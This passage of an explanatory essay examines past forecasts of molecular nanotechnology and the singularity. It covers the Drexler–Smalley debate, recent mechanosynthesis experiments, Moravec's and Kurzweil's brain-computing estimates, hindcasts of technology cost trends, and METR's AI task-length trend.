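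Even if the four-year trend had held and chips now had features 0.7 nanometres wide, this would not amount to molecular-scale control, which also requires determining which atoms are in a feature and how they are bonded. Twenty years ago, the insulator under the gate of some transistors was already only about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five layers of atoms. Chipmakers grew it over the whole wafer at once, without choosing the position of any individual atom.

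An assembler, Drexler's proposed molecular machine that builds other structures and copies of itself, would need to control where chemical reactions happen. Merkle's article lists four tools for building diamond. One pulls a hydrogen atom off the surface and leaves a reactive site, another puts a pair of carbon atoms there, a third inserts single carbon atoms, and the last caps reactive sites with hydrogen. A molecular arm about 100 nanometres long would hold the tools, but only another such arm could readily build it. Merkle suggested making the first arm with an improved microscope or from parts that assemble themselves.

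The arm would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each step fails with probability p, the chance that N steps in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Merkle put the size of an assembler at hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, with none out of place, and concluded that building one required a failure rate below one in a billion operations. Even at exactly that rate, a device that took a billion steps to build would come out perfect only 37 per cent of the time. Chemists regard a reaction with a 99 per cent yield as very good, but a thousand such steps in a row would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Ribosomes, the machines that build proteins in cells, get about one step in 10,000 wrong. Cells copy DNA with about one error in a billion by finding and correcting mistakes. Error correction is the best argument that Merkle's figure is achievable, since no single step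 then has to be that accurate.

An assembler would also have to work much faster than the probe microscopes of 1997, which took hours to arrange a few atoms. To finish a few hundred million operations in a day, it would have to do each one in a fraction of a millisecond. Even at one operation a minute, far faster than those microscopes, an object of 100 million atoms would take 190 years to build.

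None of these requirements appears on a chart of feature sizes. A forecaster could in principle plot error rates or atoms placed per second and extend those lines, but the people who named 2015 or 2020 did not plot these quantities.

### Could an assembler work at all?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought not, but he had high hopes for nanotechnology in general. Zyvex Labs, a company that works on atomically precise manufacturing, quotes his testimony to Congress in June 1999. He expected nanotechnology's impact on health and wealth to at least equal that of microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined.

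In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley raised two objections to assemblers, which became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the place where a bond forms. A machine that controlled all of them would need many manipulators, which wouldn't fit because they are made of atoms too. Also, an atom that bonds to a manipulator strongly enough to be carried may not detach from it.

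Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules reliably without gripping every atom, so Smalley's objections, if sound, would rule out life. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between the two on 1 December 2003 and letters from readers the following January (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004, bibliography). Smalley said that enzymes work in water, and that machines that needed water could not make steel, silicon or anything else whose chemistry water spoils. Without enzymes, he said, pushing two molecules together would not usually produce the desired reaction. Drexler replied that his machines would work dry, holding reactive molecules in position and bringing them together mechanically. He said he had cited enzymes only to show that guided assembly is possible.

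In 1997 Merkle had answered a simpler objection from the chemist David Jones, who had said that loose atoms would combine at once with air, water or the assembler itself. Merkle replied that assemblers would work in a vacuum or an inert gas, and that a tool held in position does not react with its holder, any more than a soldering iron burns the person using it. This answers the objection about air and water, but not Smalley's point that the neighbouring atoms help determine which reaction takes place.

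Congress asked the US National Research Council to study the matter, and a committee published *A Matter of Size* in 2006. The report found that people could calculate how assemblers might perform, but could not reliably predict which reactions, error rates, speeds and energy efficiencies they would achieve in practice. It did not call assemblers impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could be compared with the theory. These conclusions were sensible given the evidence at the time, but awkward for advocates who had promised molecular manufacturing within ten years only a year earlier.

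### How much control do chemists have now?

In 1990 IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at four degrees above absolute zero. They moved the atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by measuring the current across a tiny gap between the surface and a sharp tip. Physics Today's *News publications place a kilobyte rewritable atomic memory within physics history* describes a one-kilobyte rewritable memory that another group made in 2016 by moving chlorine atoms on copper. Neither project built a solid structure bond by bond, because the xenon atoms sat only loosely on the metal and the chlorine atoms slid between sites on a ready-made grid.

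Silicon atoms are harder to move because strong bonds hold them in place. Researchers have used the microscope to strip chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and then let in a gas that reacts only at the bare spots. This is how they make transistors that work with a single phosphorus atom. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that the gas molecules land at random angles, and that precise placement has worked for only a few elements.

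Self-assembly can produce much larger quantities. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands of DNA fold a long one into a chosen shape roughly 100 nanometres across, and a single drop of liquid yields billions of copies. Biochemists also design new proteins on computers and have bacteria make them. These methods come closest to building molecular objects to order and in bulk, and their products resemble the building blocks that Merkle proposed as an intermediate stage. But designers are limited to DNA bases or amino acids, and to shapes that form by themselves, usually in water. This is the kind of assembly that Smalley accepted.

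The newest results concern the dry chemistry that Drexler had in mind, and come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Merkle. Users of a tunnelling microscope usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of its tip are arranged. Barrera and colleagues reversed the usual setup by using a probe that ends in a clean, flat silicon crystal and scattering upright molecules on the surface opposite. Each molecule serves as a sharp tip that images the probe and as a tool that can react with it.

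The molecule stands on three legs and carries two carbon atoms at the top, capped with iodine. To remove a hydrogen atom from the probe, the researchers first raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves a very reactive carbon end. They line it up with the chosen hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt. Moving the hydrogen atom to the carbon would lower the energy by about 2 electronvolts. At a distance, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts prevents this, but the barrier vanishes as the gap closes, so the reaction happens even at four degrees above absolute zero. The procedure worked in 27 of 28 trials. The carbon pair with one free end is the hydrogen-removing tool that Merkle described in 1997.

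In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the molecule to add atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms to prepare a site and pressed the carbon pair against it. When they pulled back, the pair stayed on the silicon in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They placed nine pairs (18 atoms) in the shape of an X, and put new pairs on top of old ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, which multiply to about a 70 per cent chance of getting the eight-atom structure right.

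The results show a milder form of the problems Smalley predicted. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, pressed the same molecule against bare silicon, it delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface, which is almost exactly the sticky-finger problem. The carbon pair bonds about as strongly to the tool as to the silicon, so small differences in the surroundings determine which bond breaks. The researchers replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which strengthened the tool's bond to the carbon pair. The new tool, which also had shorter legs, never left its carbon behind and removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature range of liquid nitrogen. Smalley was right that nearby atoms affect the outcome, but he seems to have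 been wrong that a chemist would have to grip all of them, since preparing the surface and choosing the right bonds was enough for these reactions.

It is too early to rely heavily on this work. All three papers are preprints from a company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues say that their data are not public. Even 163 successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about two per cent. The largest pattern made by removing silicon involved about ten atoms. Blue and colleagues corrected one mistake by picking up a stray silicon atom left on the surface by an earlier step, but a workable factory would have to correct mistakes constantly.

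These experiments could provide the kind of record that the old forecasts lacked, but there are too few of them to fit a curve. More atoms were placed in 1990 (35 xenon) than in 2026 (18 carbon), although placing the carbon was a far greater achievement. Reducing the failure rate for single carbon pairs from seven per cent to Merkle's one in a billion would take 26 halvings, and nobody yet knows how long one halving takes.

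## How are dates for the singularity read off trends in computing?

Forecasters who date the singularity from computing trends usually fit a curve to how much computing a dollar buys, estimate how much computing a human brain does, find the year when an affordable machine will match it, and assume that suitable software will follow. A century of records supports the curve. The brain estimate is a rough conversion from biology, what counts as affordable depends on who is willing to pay, and the assumption about software has drawn most of the criticism.

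### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known conversion by comparing robot vision with the eye. As Moravec (1998) explains in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

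10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, the whole brain would do about 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, instructions a second.

Moravec tested the estimate for a brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves using the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak support for the estimate.

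He then reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when their "brains" cost $1,000. The computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030.

Moravec had been making such estimates for over twenty years, and his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how they changed. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect enough chips to match it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the same decade, suggests that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s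 he expected a suitable supercomputer in about 20 years. In *Mind Children* (1988) he raised his figure for the brain to 10¹³ and projected that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) gives 2028 as the year the two lines on his chart cross.

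Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, or about seven doublings. The amount he assumed people would spend on the computer fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which required about 21 more doublings in computing power per dollar. So his date moved from the 1980s to the 2020s mainly because he changed his mind about what people would spend. In 1998 he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when real humans cost so much less. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on computers. Moravec gave part of the reason when he wrote that big computers could do the training once, and the makers could then copy the results into any number of smaller machines.

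Vinge's forecast drew on Moravec's work. In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. That means between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's range.

Yudkowsky used the same inputs in a 1996 essay. In its opening, quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), he combines computing speeds at the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power to get 2021. He also assumed that AIs doing research would speed up each further doubling.

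### Kurzweil's equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023.

Kurzweil got this date by plotting the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from the whole twentieth century. In the mid-1990s, his *Turing's Prophecy* had described a logarithmic plot of this kind as "an essentially straight line", which indicates exponential growth. By 2001 he saw an upward bend, with the doubling time falling from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and then to about one year.

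He explains the bend with his law of accelerating returns, which he turns into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so it grows exponentially, and so does computing power:

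V(t) = V₀ · e^(kt), with k = C₁C₂

This gives a straight line on the logarithmic plot. To bend it upwards, Kurzweil adds total spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially as e^(nt). More spending means more computers, which add more knowledge, so dW/dt = C₂NV. The growth rate of V is no longer the constant k. It is k · e^(nt), which itself grows exponentially, and integrating it gives a double exponential:

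V(t) = V₀ · exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

Kurzweil claims double exponential growth, and his starting equations do lead to it, but his printed solution contains an algebra slip. The solution has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which equals b^(cdt²), so its growth rate rises only linearly.

The curve he fits to the historical data is a true double exponential. For the year Y it is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

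On this curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. The curve passes 2 × 10¹⁶ late in 2023, as Kurzweil wrote, and also matches his date of 2049 for when $1,000 buys as much computing as ten billion brains.

However, the model does not match the fitted curve well. The growth rate in the fit rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century, or 1.2 per cent a year. Because the growth rate in the model is proportional to spending, spending on computing would have had to double only once every 57 years to match the fit, but it grew far faster. If spending had doubled every ten years, the model's growth rate would have risen 1,024-fold over the century. Either extra spending adds much less to knowledge than Kurzweil assumes, or knowledge gets harder to find.

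The exponential growth also depends on the assumption that power is exactly proportional to knowledge. If power rises only with the square root of knowledge and spending is constant, power grows by the same amount each year. If it rises with the square of knowledge instead, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, because improvements in circuits, wiring and processors multiply one another. That is a fair description of the past, but it means he has built exponential growth into the model rather than derived it.

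Kurzweil accepts that progress in any particular technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He counts five such technologies in computing so far, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expects a new one to take over whenever the current one levels off, though this pattern may not continue.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also uses the law to make a much broader claim, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He doesn't show the sum, but counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives

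10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This overstates the result, because the rate reaches its new level only at the end of the decade. Counting each decade at its starting rate gives 10,230 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil's statement that a century of progress would take 25 calendar years fits the same method, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years, or 100 in all. With smooth growth, a century of progress takes 30 years. The method also explains why he gives two figures for the twentieth century. In 2001 he put the century at 25 years of progress, while the essays he reprinted in *celebrating* (2020), a collection for the anniversary of one of his books, give both 25 and 20. Adding up the decades backwards gives 20, and smooth growth gives about 14.

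The lack of a unit of progress matters much more than any of these differences. Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by how often one major technology replaces another, which depends on what he counts as major. His chart of historical milestones has the same problem.

Kurzweil expected the 25 years from 2001 to 2026 to bring four times as much progress as the whole twentieth century, and we can now check this rough prediction. Computing power has grown far more than fourfold. But the twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and electricity in most homes in rich countries, and it is hard to argue that the past 25 years have changed life four times as much.

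### What moves the date most?

Kurzweil says that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his dates by relatively few years. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings, which take about five years if computing power doubles every 18 months, as in Kendiukhov's example.

The table shows when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing if the doubling time stayed constant. It starts from Kurzweil's curve, which gives 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2000.

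| Brain's computing, per second | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 2012 | 2018 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2023 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ (a thousand times Kurzweil's) | 2033 | 2049 | 2066 |

With Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, a doubling time of two years instead of one delays the date by 23 years. At an 18-month doubling time, the brain estimate would have to be 40,000 times too low to cause the same delay. So the doubling time usually matters more than the brain estimate, and errors in it affect long forecasts most because they accumulate with every doubling.

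This tolerance has limits. Vinge reports that a minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 50 years at 18 months each. Vinge thought that in this case the singularity might never come, because chip designers would be unable to automate their work and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

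The date also depends on the assumed budget. Spending $1 billion instead of $1,000 buys a million times as much computing, which brings the date forward by 20 doublings, or 30 years if each takes 18 months. A forecaster who estimates the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten can still be wrong by decades if they misjudge how much a government or company will spend.

### Does software follow hardware?

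In the 1970s many AI researchers thought hardware mattered little. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were hopelessly slow. He points out in his 1998 paper that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, yet a typical AI program still ran at only about a million instructions a second, because researchers bought cheaper machines as budgets tightened and research groups multiplied. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year. By 1998 it had reached 500 million instructions a second, and programs had started to read text and recognise speech reasonably well.

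This is good evidence that slow computers had held AI back, but much weaker evidence that human-level software appears once hardware matches a brain. Moravec notes that by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and reached over 10¹³ operations a second, his 1988 figure for the brain. Nobody had software that could turn such a machine into a humanlike mind. Moravec could reply that nobody had tried, because roboticists had no access to the supercomputers of the time.

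Moravec also allowed for a delay, with later dates for robots that equal people than for the hardware. The Elon University database quotes him as saying in 1995 that by 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he said that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

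Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. He predicted that scanners would improve exponentially, that blood-cell-sized robots would map the brain from inside by 2030, and that engineers would reproduce how each region works. This step helps explain why he expected the hardware in 2023 but human-level AI only in 2029.

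Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that a trend of this kind can stop even if it has held so far. Faster computers would not produce a singularity without much better software, which in their view required a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They expected progress toward that understanding to get harder, because each discovery about the brain reveals more detail to explain, and they called the resulting slowdown the "complexity brake". It implies that exponential improvement in brain scanners does not by itself make knowledge of the brain grow exponentially.

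Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He compared technological trends to the laws of gases, where individual molecules move unpredictably but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly. He also denied that software progress was slow, citing a government report on one planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. According to the report, better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

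He replied to the complexity brake that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, so it cannot be too complicated to understand. In one of the reprinted essays, he says the genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to 23 million, less than a word processor. The genome's size does limit how much information evolution had to supply. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand, and the genome produces a brain only with the help of living cells and years of learning.

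Developers built the most successful AI systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, without first mapping the brain or explaining how people think. The complexity brake therefore applied to a route they did not need, and they did not need Kurzweil's brain scans either. Kurzweil had also suggested in 2001 that computers would learn by reading the world's literature, which he expected them to be able to do by the 2010s.

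The change also surprised Moravec. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people coded for particular functions, and had not foreseen that neural networks would develop such abilities from data so quickly.

Yudkowsky came to reject the whole method, including his own early use of it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues through an imaginary conversation with Moravec that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of the first but no graph of the other two. The computing required falls as knowledge grows, so the available computing should eventually be enough, but a graph of available computing alone can't show when.

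Yudkowsky adds that the brain is a poor guide to how much computing an AI needs, because the two use computing differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The imaginary Moravec answers that blind evolution produced intelligence with about this much computing, so competent engineers should be able to do it with a similar amount. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, the computers of the time should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

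The essay is unfair to Moravec in saying that he predicted human-level AI for about 2010. *Mind Children* gave that date for sufficiently powerful supercomputers and 2030 for personal computers. But Yudkowsky's central objection is sound. An estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date only if we also know how efficiently people will use the hardware, and Moravec had no way to measure that. Hardware still matters, since neural networks improved enormously as developers gave them more computing power. This is closer to what Moravec expected than to what McCarthy expected.

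### Which dates have passed?

The forecasts of hardware have done better than those of human-level intelligence, and Moravec's hardware dates have done better than Kurzweil's.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1970s | Machines equal humans | 1980s | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Reached by 2004 |
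| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second in home computers | Before 2030 | Roughly reached |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in a supercomputer | 2010 | Reached about 2012 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | The same for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed |
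| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

A graphics card that sold for about $1,000 in 2023 could do roughly 5 × 10¹³ standard arithmetic operations a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision that suits neural networks. Kurzweil's forecast was therefore 50 to 400 times too high. The same card comes close to Moravec's figure at standard precision and exceeds it at low precision. But Moravec also said a humanlike machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, and such a card has about 16,000.

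Kurzweil still emphasises the long trend. *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his later statements, quotes him as saying that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computing as in 1939. That is 56 doublings over about 85 years, an average of one every 18 months. This average can't show whether the doubling time has kept shrinking, as it does on his 2001 curve.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on a threshold that he chose. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he picked the year when he expected people to create a billion times as much machine intelligence as all the human intelligence then in existence. Yudkowsky recalls asking him in about 2004 why Moore's law should stay on the same track for decades after machines reach human level and can do research themselves. Kurzweil answered that the machines' faster research would be needed to keep it on track. He repeated both dates, 2029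 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Other forecasters have also missed some of their dates. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. The paper found no good evidence that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it.

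Kurzweil made his 2029 prediction in 1999 and has kept to it since. It was 30 years ahead, slightly longer than that typical gap, and most AI researchers thought it extreme at the time. Forecasts published in 2026 fall on both sides of 2029, ranging from the next few years to the middle of the century. They differ partly because some forecasters define human-level AI much more strictly than others. According to Infobae, when a journalist asked Moravec in 2026 whether his 1988 prediction still held, he said that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

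If human-level AI does arrive around 2029, that will be only modest evidence for Kurzweil's method. His hardware forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of at least 50, and he expected the software to come from brain scans, which it did not. With 95 predictions spread over many decades, someone was also likely to come close to the right year.

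## How far can an exponential trend be extended?

Researchers have tested the cost trends of dozens of technologies and found that the trends hold well enough to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, with errors of a fairly predictable size. Predictions of the singularity often look further ahead. Kurzweil, for example, published his date of 2045 forty years in advance. Extrapolating that far also assumes that growth will not reach a limit before then.

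### How well have past trends held?

The best evidence comes from hindcasting, in which a researcher fits a curve to the data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). The technologies ranged from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer, with records of 10 to 39 years.

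The researchers compared six formulas. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which unit cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Computer hardware improved much faster than most of the other technologies, but the shape of its curve was not unusual.

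Forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then

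cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. A follow-up test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether costs fall with time or with production, but the difference matters for long forecasts. Suppose a is 10 per cent a year, g is 20 per cent a year, and factories then stop increasing their yearly output. Over the next 20 years, Moore's law says the cost will fall by a factor of 7.4. Wright's law says 2.2.

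Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. For the other 53 they treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of yearly changes in the record and τ the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is roughly

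K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the bracket comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated average rate. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the historical record. In longer forecasts, error in the estimated rate contributes more uncertainty than future shocks do.

The cost of transistors, for example, fell at a continuous rate of 0.50 a year, or about 39 per cent, with K at 0.24. The 38 years of data give 37 yearly changes. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracket equals 20 + 400/37, or 30.8, and the standard deviation is 0.24 × √30.8, or 1.33. But when Farmer and Lafond checked 6,391 hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice what this rule predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the variance raises the standard deviation to about 1.9. The central forecast is that cost will fall 22,000-fold, and two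 standard deviations either side gives a range of about 500-fold to 950,000-fold.

That range of costs is enormous, but it translates into a fairly narrow range of dates. At 0.50 a year, two standard deviations amount to seven and a half years of progress, so a cost level due in 20 years should arrive at most about that early or late. For a forecast 40 years ahead, which is further than anyone tested, the margin is about 12 years. Transistor costs fell unusually steadily, though. For solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10 per cent a year with K at 0.15, the same calculation gives a margin of about 24 years on a 20-year forecast.

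The solar trend has held up so far. Panels cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and a steady 10 per cent annual fall would have brought them to about 27 cents by 2024. The actual price that year was around 10 cents, a large miss but still within two standard deviations.

These tests are strong evidence against the view that technological trends are an illusion of hindsight. But Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, including data from later years that a real forecaster would not have had. That probably makes the trends look a little more reliable than they were. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast. A random walk with a constant average rate has no limit, so the seven-year margin doesn't allow for the possibility that progress reaches one.

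### Why an S-curve is hard to see coming

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed would be at f/(1 − f) of that ceiling. The logistic curve is therefore lower than the exponential by a fraction f, and its percentage growth rate has fallen from its initial value by the same fraction.

| Logistic curve, share of ceiling | Exponential compared with logistic | Growth rate compared with the start | Original doubling times since 10% |
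|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 90% | 0 |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 times | 50% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 4 times | 25% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 10 times | 10% | 6.3 |

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below the exponential, and a doubling time that started at 24 months has lengthened to less than 27. Nobody could detect this difference in the transistor data, where a typical shock changes the cost by about a quarter in one year. The halfway point, where the percentage growth rate has halved, is then only about three of the original doubling times away. That gives a little over six years' warning at best for a quantity that doubles every two years, and less than two years for one that doubles every seven months.

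### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known recent trend in AI doubles about that fast. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, METR has 228 such tasks. Engineers attempted most of them against the clock, and experts supplied the times for the other 29 per cent. METR runs each AI on the tasks and fits a curve for its probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

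log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects how capable the AI is, and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at a little over five hours. A horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, is five doublings away. AI would reach it in the middle of 2028 at the slower rate and in February 2027 at the faster one.

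Forecasts that assume different doubling times diverge quickly as an exponential trend is extended. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits an exponential to the length of task that ten GPT models, released between February 2019 and November 2025, can complete with 80 per cent probability, and extends it to the end of 2030. Over those five additional years, task length would grow by a factor of about 740 with a doubling time of 196 days, and by a factor of about two million with a doubling time of 89 days.

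In their tests, Farmer and Lafond made smaller errors when they used more years of data, which supports using the longer window. In this case the shorter window did better, at least at first. Four months after Claude Opus 4.5, the slower rate gives a horizon of about 8 hours and the faster one about 14. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists a horizon of 16 hours or more.

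METR could not measure this more exactly because it had nearly run out of hard tasks. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and its longest tasks take people about 30 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. A test with a maximum score can also create an S-curve, because scores level off once AIs solve nearly every task, even if the AIs are still improving.

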